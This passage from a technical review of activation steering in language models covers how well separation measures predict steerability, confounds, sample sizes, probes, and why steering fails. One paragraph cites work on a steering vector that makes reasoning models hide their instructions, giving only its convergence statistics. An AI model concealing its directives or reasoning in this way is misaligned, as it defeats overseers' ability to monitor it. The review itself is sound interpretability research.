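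Braun also projected the activations onto lines chosen by two kinds of linear classifier, and even the hard-to-steer datasets separated with little or no overlap. This separation is weak evidence of another case where a probe can detect a concept that steering can't control, because Braun trained the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations that the plots show. Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, and with fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling, including a random one.

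### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, with 26 on personality and opinions, 7 on safety and 5 on truthfulness. They computed the steering vector and the separation measures from half of each dataset, and measured steerability on the other half, using Tan and colleagues' definition.

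Their main measure is the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

where ‖v‖² is the squared distance between the two means and Tr Σ₊ is the variance of the positive activations, added up over all dimensions. Tr Σ₋ is the same for the negative activations.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the positive examples average (2, 0) while the negative examples average (0, 0). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 3. The squared distance between the averages is 4 and the total spread is (1 + 3) + (1 + 3) = 8, so their ratio is 0.5. If the variance of the second number rises to 15, the total spread grows to 32 and the ratio drops to 0.125. The discriminability index is 2 in both cases, because it includes only the spread along the steering line. Multiplying every activation by 10 would raise the squared distance from 4 to 400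 but leave both the ratio and the index unchanged.

Bhattarai and Alhanai computed four measures for every dataset at every layer and correlated them with steerability. Besides the signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement, they used manifold capacity, which reflects how few random dimensions are enough to tell the two groups apart, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the differences between pairs occupy.

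| Measure | Linear correlation with steerability, lowest to highest of six models | Rank correlation, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

They call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models, so the two predict steerability about equally well. With the models pooled, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed average differences between layers, so the ratio does more than identify layers where everything steers well.

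Part of the correlation may come from the method itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai added each vector at its original length, so a behaviour whose two means lie further apart received a larger steering vector at the same nominal strength. A larger distance therefore raises both the signal-to-noise ratio and the steerability. On the 26 personality datasets, the squared distance alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the smaller Qwen model, its correlation was higher than that of the full ratio (0.67 against 0.58).

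Length can't fully explain this, though. In the two Llama models, the squared distance alone had correlations of −0.03 and 0.12, while the ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. The wrong-way shares also support this, because lengthening a vector increases its effect but, at least for small pushes, does not change whether it helps or hurts.

More fundamentally, the ratio depends only on the activations at one layer, not on what later layers do with them. In the two-number model from the first section, the squared distance between the formal and casual means is 1 and the total spread is 2, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is the same with the original weights, where steering does nothing, and with the repaired weights, where the steerability is 3. A concept that a model represents but doesn't use can therefore have a high ratio and still fail to steer, as happened with Walsh and Barkett's distinction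 between paper and realised gains.

### Testing whether separation finds the right direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steering because it indicates whether the difference of means has found the concept's true direction. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they built artificial activations of the form

x = a·v₀ + Σ bᵢvᵢ

where v₀ is the true direction of the concept and the vᵢ are background features, of which 20 to 120 were active at a time. The amount of the concept, a, was on average 0.2 to 1.8 higher in the positive examples than in the negative ones. The background amounts bᵢ followed the same distribution in both groups. For each setting they drew 400 pairs, computed the difference of means and measured its cosine with v₀.

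Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine. It correlated only weakly with the number of active background features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped (−0.01). In this setting, the ratio indicates how accurately the difference of means recovers the concept, but it is a poor measure of how crowded the space is.

The close match follows partly from arithmetic. Because the background was the same in both groups, the difference of means would point exactly along v₀ with unlimited examples, so the only error comes from sampling. With n independent examples in each group, the expected squared error is (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)/n. Dividing this by the squared distance between the true means gives 1/(n·SNR), so a higher SNR must mean better recovery.

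Real contrastive examples can also differ in more than the intended concept, which causes an error separate from sampling error. If the formal texts in a dataset are also longer than the casual ones, the difference of means will mix formality with length. The two groups may then separate well, giving a high ratio even though the vector points partly in the wrong direction. The artificial data had no such confound. The test also used no language model, so it could not show that a well-recovered direction steers.

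### A null result over 50 behaviours

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about separation. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including double spacing, talking like a pirate, sycophancy and impersonating Albert Einstein. The model answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

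Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045 and the rank correlation was −0.122, neither significantly different from zero. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with that of Braun and colleagues as a sign that such predictions are controversial.

Bas and Novak do not make clear how they measured separation. In one passage, they describe it as the size of the average difference between positive and negative activations. In their list of statistical tests, they describe it as the average difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples, which would be a difference between GPT-4.1's scores and would not involve activations.

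Their regression results fit the second description better. In a regression with one predictor, dividing the correlation by the slope gives the ratio of the predictor's spread to the outcome's. They report a correlation of −0.045 and a slope of −0.055, so the predictor's spread was about 0.8 times that of the outcome, the average trait scores. Such similar spreads would be unsurprising if the predictor was also a score from 0 to 100, but something of a coincidence if it was a distance between activations.

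On either description, Bas and Novak did not divide the difference by the spread within each group. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results for the same model show how much this can matter. The squared distance alone had a linear correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for the signal-to-noise ratio. The comparison is imperfect because Bhattarai and Alhanai pooled all layers. Raw distance also had some predictive value in their data, with a rank correlation of 0.49 for the squared distance alone.

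The two studies also measured success differently. An average trait score measures how strongly the steered model shows a behaviour, whereas steerability measures how much steering changes it. A behaviour the model already shows without steering may score 90 even if the vector does nothing, while one that steering raises from 5 to 50 would look less successful by trait score. Bas and Novak also found that trait scores rose at low steering strengths and fell at high ones, so a straight line would fit the response poorly.

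The results therefore do not contradict each other. Bas and Novak's finding is a reason not to choose behaviours by how strikingly the examples differ, but they did not test the signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai looked only at the scores of answer options, so their correlations may not hold for open-ended text.

### Why individual prompts respond differently

Steering can work well on average and still fail on many questions. Braun found that even in the six datasets where steering worked best, it shifted the model in the wrong direction on between 9.5 and 22.5% of the questions.

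Gao and colleagues argue that this can happen even if every concept has a fixed direction, because the directions overlap. For any one prompt, the ideal steering vector is the difference between its activation and the activation of a version of the prompt that expresses the concept. A vector averaged over many examples deviates somewhat from that ideal, which strengthens some other concepts and weakens others. These changes may make the target concept more or less likely to appear, depending on the mixture of concepts in the prompt.

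The mixture of concepts can't be worked out from the ideal push if there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, if three concept directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, one unit of each adds up to zero. One unit of the first concept alone then gives the same vector as two units of the first plus one unit of each of the others. Two prompts can therefore need the same push but contain different mixtures, and the same steering vector may work on one and fail on the other.

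Gao and colleagues tested this account with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they removed the part of the steering vector that deviated from a prompt's ideal push, the text stayed coherent at higher strengths, but the concept took more steering to appear. They also found that prompts with similar ideal pushes did not respond at more similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.034 across pairs of prompts). They conclude that one can measure a concept's average steerability but cannot predict the outcome for a single prompt from these vectors. The lack of correlation fits their theory, although errors by the language model that judged the outputs could also have contributed.

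*MetaSteer* (2026) starts from a different explanation, that a concept's representation changes with the input. If a concept lies along a curved surface, the right steering direction changes from point to point, so no single vector can fit every context. The paper therefore proposes a nonlinear edit that depends on the input.

Braun also takes low agreement between examples as a sign that a behaviour is not linear. But unrelated features that vary a lot between the two members of each pair will also lower agreement, even when the concept has the same direction everywhere.

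### Does separation cause good steering?

All the evidence that separation predicts steering is correlational. Braun suggests that good separation and good steering may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, and Bhattarai and Alhanai also allow for an unknown common cause. A direct test would change the separation and check whether the steering changed. Braun considers this infeasible for now because it would require controlling, during training, how a model represents a behaviour.

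Braun's comparison of prompt formats comes fairly close to such a test, at least for agreement. Adding an instruction or worked examples to the prompts that produced the vectors made the activation differences from the prompt pairs agree more with one another. The vectors also changed a great deal, and the cosine between vectors from different formats was sometimes as low as 0.07. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were generally hard to steer with the rest. Braun evaluated all the vectors on the same plain questions, which may have favoured the vectors from plain prompts.

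This is probably because every positive prompt for a behaviour began with the same instruction or examples. The differences therefore all include that text's effect on the activations, whether or not that effect changes the behaviour. Agreement between the differences may still be useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but rewriting the prompts to increase it may not improve control.

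## Do more examples repair a weak steering vector?

More contrastive examples make a steering vector less noisy, but published tests suggest that most vectors change little after about 150 pairs, and some after a few dozen. Beyond that point, the choice of examples matters more than their number. If the positive texts differ from the negative ones in topic as well as in the intended concept, adding pairs only gives a more precise estimate of a vector that mixes the two.

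### Noise and bias

A difference of means can point away from the concept because of noise or bias. Noise comes from chance differences between texts, which a small sample does not average out. Bias comes from anything besides the concept that consistently distinguishes the positive texts from the negative ones, so it is the same in every sample.

To see how noise shrinks, let v be the true difference between the two means and v̂ the estimate from n independent examples in each set. The expected squared length of the error is ‖v‖²/(n·SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and if the error spreads over many of them, it lies almost at right angles to v. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

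‖v̂‖² ≈ ‖v‖² + ‖v‖²/(n·SNR)

and the squared cosine between the estimate and the true difference is

cos² ≈ ‖v‖²/‖v̂‖² ≈ n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR)

With a ratio of 0.05, the squared cosine is 0.50 at 20 examples and 0.93 at 250. It depends only on the product of the ratio and the number of examples, so a concept with a tenth of the ratio needs ten times as many examples to reach the same squared cosine. More data can therefore help with a weakly represented concept, as long as noise is the problem.

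Now take the earlier case in which the positive texts are also longer than the negative ones, and suppose that length shifts the activations as much as the concept does, in a direction w at right angles to v. The two means then differ by v + w, and the squared cosine with v becomes

cos² ≈ 1 / (2 + 1/(n·SNR))

which can never exceed one half. The table gives the cosines themselves, again with a ratio of 0.05 for the concept alone.

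| Examples per set | Cosine with the concept, no confound | Cosine with the concept, equal confound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how large the confounds are in a typical dataset. A vector with a cosine of 0.71 to the concept direction can still steer the model, but it pushes towards longer text as hard as it pushes towards the concept. The confound would also roughly double the measured signal-to-noise ratio.

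### Confounds in practice

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound. For ten concepts from AXBENCH, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their steering vector was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means.

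With the skewed examples, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583, so the examples had contained enough information about the concept.

That repair requires knowing what the confound is. Xenos and colleagues also tested a method that needs only examples of other concepts. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. This largely removes a topic that varies within every concept's examples. With the skewed examples, the method scored 0.543.

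Real confounds can be harder to spot. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that could not recognise contradictions. For example, when told that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. They computed a steering vector from the difference between problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. When they applied the vector only to the problems the model had been getting wrong, accuracy rose to 100%.

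The model answered "entailment" to almost everything, so the problems it got right were nearly all entailments and the ones it got wrong were contradictions. The vector had captured a preference for one answer label. When Yuan and Vlachos applied it to entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions. More problems of the same kind would have produced the same vector, since the ones the model got right would still have been nearly all entailments.

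*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes a similar failure with formality. Steering a model to write formal reviews made it repeat "president of the Senate" because the features used for steering had picked up the vocabulary of their source texts. The remedy was to take the examples from 20,000 film reviews labelled by a formality classifier, which kept the subject matter similar.

### How quickly steering vectors settle

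Braun also measured how quickly steering vectors converged on his 36 datasets as he added examples. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, repeating each draw 25 times. In most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The vectors for the behaviours that steered best also converged fastest.

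A version of the noise formula for matched pairs accounts for this pattern. Whatever the two members of a pair share cancels in the subtraction, so only the variation between the pair differences matters. If a typical difference is r times as long as the steering vector, then

cos² ≈ n / (n + r² − 1)

In Braun's data, r was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable. With r = 2, the formula gives a cosine of 0.88 at 10 pairs and 0.99 at 150. With r = 4, the cosine is 0.63 at 10 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

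*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports even faster convergence for a vector that makes a model hide its instructions when it reasons. In Qwen3-14B, the vector built from 5 pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.939 with the vector built from all the pairs, and this rose to 0.993 with 40 pairs. In MiniMax-M2.5, the similarity was 0.791 with 5 pairs and 0.978 with 40.

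These comparisons make the smaller samples look somewhat better than they are, because the reference set contains them. Even if Braun's 500 differences had been pure noise, a vector from 150 of them would have had a cosine of about 0.55 with the vector from all 500. A stricter test splits the examples into two halves and compares their vectors. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* also reports this test, with cosines of about 0.985 in Qwen3-14B but only 0.82 to 0.88 in MiniMax-M2.5.

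The split also lets a researcher estimate noise without knowing the true direction. The expected cosine between the two halves' independent vectors is about n·SNR/(1 + n·SNR), where n is the number of examples per class in each half. This equals the squared cosine between either vector and the direction they both converge to as n grows. A value of 0.82 therefore means that each vector has a cosine of about 0.91 with that direction. The test cannot detect bias that both halves share.

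A vector can be good enough for steering before its direction stops changing. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers after researchers removed many of their weights. Without steering, one model finished 34.2% of its answers to a set of coding problems. Steering raised this to between 52.9 and 57.6%, and 50 examples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set.

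Bas and Novak found a different benefit of larger sets, which allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. The paper plots this only for a "vegan" persona, so it is unclear how general the result is.

The noise formula likely explains this. Steering multiplies the noise in a vector along with the concept. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, the noise from 20 examples is as long as the true difference. With 250 examples it is only 28% as long, so a developer can steer more strongly before the noise damages the text. The formula also predicts the observation that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrinks as the sample grows, because noise adds length to a vector and averaging over more examples reduces it.

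The number of examples can overstate how much data there is. Bas and Novak's standard set for each behaviour had 200 examples, made by combining five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions. Adding more questions would not average out quirks in the wording of those prompts, because there would still be only five on each side.

### Learning curves for probes

Probe performance also levels off, but the number of examples probes need varies much more. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six models to detect when a model needs an outside tool. With 90 labelled examples, every probe had an AUROC above 0.81. Going from 450 to 900 examples raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

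Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, followed the curve much further, from 32 to a million labels. They used pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with a false answer. For these true and false statements, the error of a probe, defined as 1 − AUROC, roughly followed

E(D) = E_floor + (0.5 − E_floor) · D₀/(D + D₀)

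where D is the number of labels and D₀ is the number at which the error has covered half the distance from chance to its floor. In the Qwen2.5 family, D₀ was 8,200 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. With a million labels, the smallest model's probe still had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.056 for the largest.

The smaller model's floor depends on the probe as well as on what the model's activations contain. These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token. A simpler probe that reads one token at one layer came close to its own floor with fewer labels, but the larger probe overtook it when there were many labels.

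### Choosing examples and token positions

Variety can matter more than quantity if a concept covers several kinds of cases. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts on 10 to 590 artificial conversations. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, and most probes for harmful replies stopped at 110 to 350. Probes that detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

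Instruction-following was no harder to learn than the other two concepts within a single kind of case, such as unjustified refusals or answers that contradict a supplied document. For all three concepts, the probe made half its total gain on a given kind with a median of only 7 to 11 examples of that kind. But the probe generalized less well from one kind of instruction-following case to the others. Its AUROC on the other kinds was 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation. Collecting hundreds of unjustified refusals may therefore reveal little about how the model represents other ways of ignoring an instruction.

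The choice of examples matters for steering as well as for the probes Checkervarty studied. In *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026), vectors from seven datasets, each with 128 examples per class, could change the model's response on 73% to 99% of the prompts tested, depending on the dataset.

The token position from which a researcher reads the activations can also matter. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of activations while applying the vector in the same way. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards mentioning an object, adopting a style, refusing or talking nonsense. The success rate was 19.8% with activations averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour, and 47.6% with activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for it.

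Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour. Vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer also steered fairly well, but their success rate fell by 8 to 22 percentage points when the researchers removed the part that pointed along a direction obtained from such moments.

Even these activations contain unrelated material. A prompt meant to make a model talk about dogs might end with an unfinished reply, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", and the activation at "my" also reflects the question and the grammar. Ye and colleagues ran the same ending without the earlier instruction and examples about dogs, then subtracted the resulting activation from the original. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaging these differences gave vectors that succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast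 with negative examples. They reported the best result over many layers and strengths, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

This account is harder to reconcile with Braun's finding that no prompt format steered clearly better than the rest, because he took the activation at the answer letter in some formats and just before the answer in others. But Braun tested only the choice between two answer options at a fixed layer, while Ye and colleagues judged whole replies and searched for the best layer for each source.

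### What a plateau tells the user

When more examples no longer change a steering vector, it has converged for that kind of text, prompt format and token position, but it may not point in the concept's direction. In Braun's experiments, vectors from prompts with an instruction, read just before the answer, converged fastest. In most datasets, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. Yet the vectors for one behaviour differed greatly between prompt formats, so they cannot all point in the direction of the behaviour alone.

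A model may represent a concept even when performance stays poor as the dataset grows. Checkervarty had language models write training conversations from only a general description of instruction-following, and the resulting probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 at 590 examples. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when its training examples came from the test distributions. The information was in the activations, but the probes trained on the first set of examples did not detect it reliably.

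If a vector barely changes as examples are added and still steers badly, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help. A developer can instead vary the topics, match the negative examples more closely to the positive ones, or take activations from a different token. Yuan and Vlachos's test can help uncover a confound by applying the vector to related tasks that the model already does well and checking whether the model starts making mistakes.

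## Does a failed steering attempt show that the concept is missing?

A model may still have a concept that steering fails to elicit. Models often express such concepts when prompted, and researchers have made many apparently unsteerable concepts steerable by computing the vector differently. Steering can also fail because it is too strong, or too crude for a concept that matters only at certain points in a text. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing, and a convincing case requires several kinds of test to fail.

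### Playing Marie Curie

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on their 50 behaviours. The prompt was one line, "You are" followed by a description of the persona, and then the question. These are the average trait scores out of 100, with steering applied to Llama 3.1 8B as before:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
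| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but does not easily "inject" knowledge. On this account, a steering vector can make a model more neurotic, but it can't supply the fact that Marie Curie discovered radium.

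The prompting scores make it unlikely that the model lacked information about Curie. The prompt named a persona but contained no biography, so the information in the answers came from the model's weights, which steering leaves unchanged. The failure therefore shows only that adding one vector at one layer did not elicit that information. This argument assumes that the same model produced the prompted and steered answers. The paper's text gives Llama 3.1 8B as the prompted model, but one figure caption gives Llama 2 70B.

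The steering may have failed because the vector adds the same numbers whatever the question. When a prompt names Curie instead, the model can use the name at every later token, so it can bring up radium when asked about her work and Warsaw when asked about her childhood. The vector is also an average over 20 questions, which probably keeps what Curie's answers have in common, such as their manner, and cancels the facts specific to one answer.

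The split between disposition and knowledge is also less clear than the averages suggest. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and formatting reached the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. This reverses their order in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. Public figures had the lowest average and peak scores. For pirates, at least, the wrong steering strength may explain the lower average better than missing knowledge does.

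### Unsteerable concepts that became steerable

The token used to read the activations can determine whether a concept seems steerable, and it also affected Ye and colleagues' success rates. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this on 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts were fears, moods, places a person might love, academic experts and personas, including named people such as Einstein. To find each vector, they used 400 prompts asking for the model's thoughts on a general statement. Half of the prompts began with an instruction, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

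Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which open the model's reply. Steering with activations from the first token succeeded on 74.5% of the tests for fears, compared with 9.3% for the second. For moods, the success rate was 72.5% with the first token and 99.0% with the third. Earlier work had used the third token for everything, with an average success rate of 49.3%. A researcher who used only that token would have found nearly all fears unsteerable.

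At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose the token that attended most to the instruction. The usual method of finding the vector gives every prompt with the instruction a label of 1, but an instruction to be afraid of snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky. They therefore used graded labels, which record how much the chosen token attended to the instruction in each prompt.

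| Concepts | Third token throughout | Token chosen by attention | Chosen token and graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

These vectors came from a nonlinear learning method, but the choice of token also helped the ordinary difference of means, which rose from 42.1% to 74.4%. In every case the researchers steered all layers except the first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering only the layers where the chosen tokens attended most to the instruction brought no gain over steering all the layers, although these high-attention layers worked much better than the low-attention ones.

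The model answered five questions per concept in at most 20 words each, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fitted the concept. The scoring was lenient because a question counted as a success if any of six to ten steering strengths worked. A developer who has to fix one strength in advance should expect lower rates. This leniency cannot explain the improvement, because it applied to every method. Graded labels had more strengths to choose from, but giving the ordinary labels the same range changed their results by no more than about 5 points. Graded labels did not help every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, they lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they caught up with ordinary labels only when the researchers tripled the number of examples.

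Some of the steered answers contain knowledge as well as style. When the model was steered towards a number theorist and asked what question got it hooked, it brought up the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. With a vector from a different token, it had talked about black holes. Steering towards Cairo produced a sunset by the Nile. The Einstein vector produced little physics, but it made the model address a five-year-old as "mein young friend". A short answer needs only one apt association, which is much easier than keeping up a consistent biography, but these examples suggest that vectors can call up at least some knowledge.

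### One push for every token

Formatting is another case where steering fails to bring out an ability that models plainly have. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and steered with differences of means and probes. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it no longer made sense, and successful otherwise.

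Formatting and other surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, had the lowest success rates in all three models with both methods, at 7 to 15%. The rates were 13 to 30% for tone and discourse, such as sarcasm or asking a clarifying question, and 13 to 27% for personas, topics and overall framing. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface features less well than more abstract ones.

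These rates look low partly because they pool every steering strength, 45 for differences of means and 18 for probes. A concept that steers perfectly at 5 of the 45 strengths and fails at the rest has a pooled rate of 11%, although a developer could use one of the five. The rates therefore measure how wide the usable range of strengths is, not the best result for each concept. Fan and colleagues also included some formats they expected to be nearly impossible to steer, such as exactly three bullet points.

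A format like that needs different changes to the activations at different tokens, because the model has to start a bullet point three times and then stop. A steering vector makes the same change at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, show that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. They ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others.

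They then built a form of steering that imitates this pattern:

h' = h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is a fixed direction, and λ(h) sets the strength for each token from that token's activation. Training finds z, w and b from example replies without changing the model's weights.

Phi-3-mini's output complied with 12 kinds of formatting instruction 11.9% of the time when the model received neither the instructions nor steering. Adding a trained vector of constant strength at one layer left compliance about the same, at 11.6%. Letting the strength vary by token at the same layer raised it to 62.8%, compared with 72.5% for a prompt. In three other models, the constant vector reached 11 to 19%, the variable one 55 to 66% and the prompt 62 to 86%. Heyman and Vandeputte did not tune the overall strength in this test, which may have lowered the constant vector's scores. Using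 constant vectors at every layer instead of one also worked far better, reaching 37 to 69%.

Steering along one direction has limits even when its strength can vary. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that one direction cannot convey. For several kinds, training also barely brought the steered activations closer to those the prompt produced, which suggests that the prompt acts along more than one direction.

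A fixed vector can also fail because the concept is encoded nonlinearly, as in the middle of Billa's three regimes. Suppose that in the two-number model, a message is formal when both numbers have the same sign. To make a casual letter at (1, −1) formal without changing what kind of message it is, steering must add 2 to the second number. For a casual text message at (−1, 1), it must subtract 2. These changes cancel, which is why the difference of means was zero. A large fixed vector such as (2, 2) would make every message formal, but it would also turn the text messages into letters. An edit of 2·h1·(0, 1), which depends on the activation, makes both casual messages formal without changing their type. Heyman and Vandeputte's results fit this explanation, but they also fit a linear concept that the model needs only at certain moments.

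### Too strong a push

A developer who sees no effect will naturally increase the steering strength, and the output may then fall apart before the concept appears. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate two effects of strength that are easy to confuse. For each question they take two sensible answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, with probabilities p₊ and p₋. They define

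preference = log(p₊ / p₋)

utility = log((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give, and utility measures how likely it is to give either. Suppose that p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.1 before steering, and that strong steering changes them to 0.03 and 0.001. The preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, because the first answer is now 30 times as likely as the second. But the chance of either sensible answer drops from 40% to about 3%.

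In experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference rose steadily at low strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger. The paper proposes that training leaves a model's activations in a limited region of the space, and that the later layers work reliably only there. Weak steering keeps activations near this region, but strong steering produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training. The paper assumes that this region exists, and curves derived from that assumption fit the measurements well. Scaling up LoRA and other weight updates produced similar curves, so the problem is not limited to steering vectors.

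Steering did the same damage in Bas and Novak's experiments. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. Averages over many steering strengths will include incoherent or irrelevant answers, and a low trait score on those answers is weak evidence that the model lacks the trait.

Fan and colleagues show that a developer can often tell early which way steering is failing. They trained a classifier on how steering changed the activations during the first few tokens of an answer. On concepts it had not been trained on, the classifier distinguished the three outcomes fairly well (an average F1 score of around 0.7, where 1 is perfect). Using it, they found a working strength in about 98% of the cases where any strength worked, while generating only 11% as much text as a full search. This doesn't conflict with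 Gao and colleagues' failure to predict the outcome for individual prompts, because the classifier uses activations recorded after steering has begun.

### Control at the cost of other abilities

Steering can also succeed at its task and still be unusable because it damages something else. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, using differences of means. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, he chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the drop in scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then checked each choice on new questions.

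With the 1-point limit, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer. In 23 of the other 24, steering changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 of those stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both checks, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. The vectors nearly always changed the behaviour, but the limit on damage ruled most of them out. Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to Raj's cautious statistics, since he required the lower end of each confidence interval to stay within the limit.

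Performance fell more on tests outside the protected set. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. However, Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

The effects of steering also carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free text. On a scale of 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he steered towards it or against it. Bas and Novak report that steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, and they count it among the most steerable behaviours. Raj's result suggests that some of that rise could come from general disruption, because a disrupted model also hallucinates.

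### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues also compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on AXBENCH's 500 concepts. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept. Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2 and LoRA fine-tuning 0.615, both far above the difference of means. The best steering vector, ReFT-r1, which is trained both to detect the concept and to produce it, averaged 0.543.

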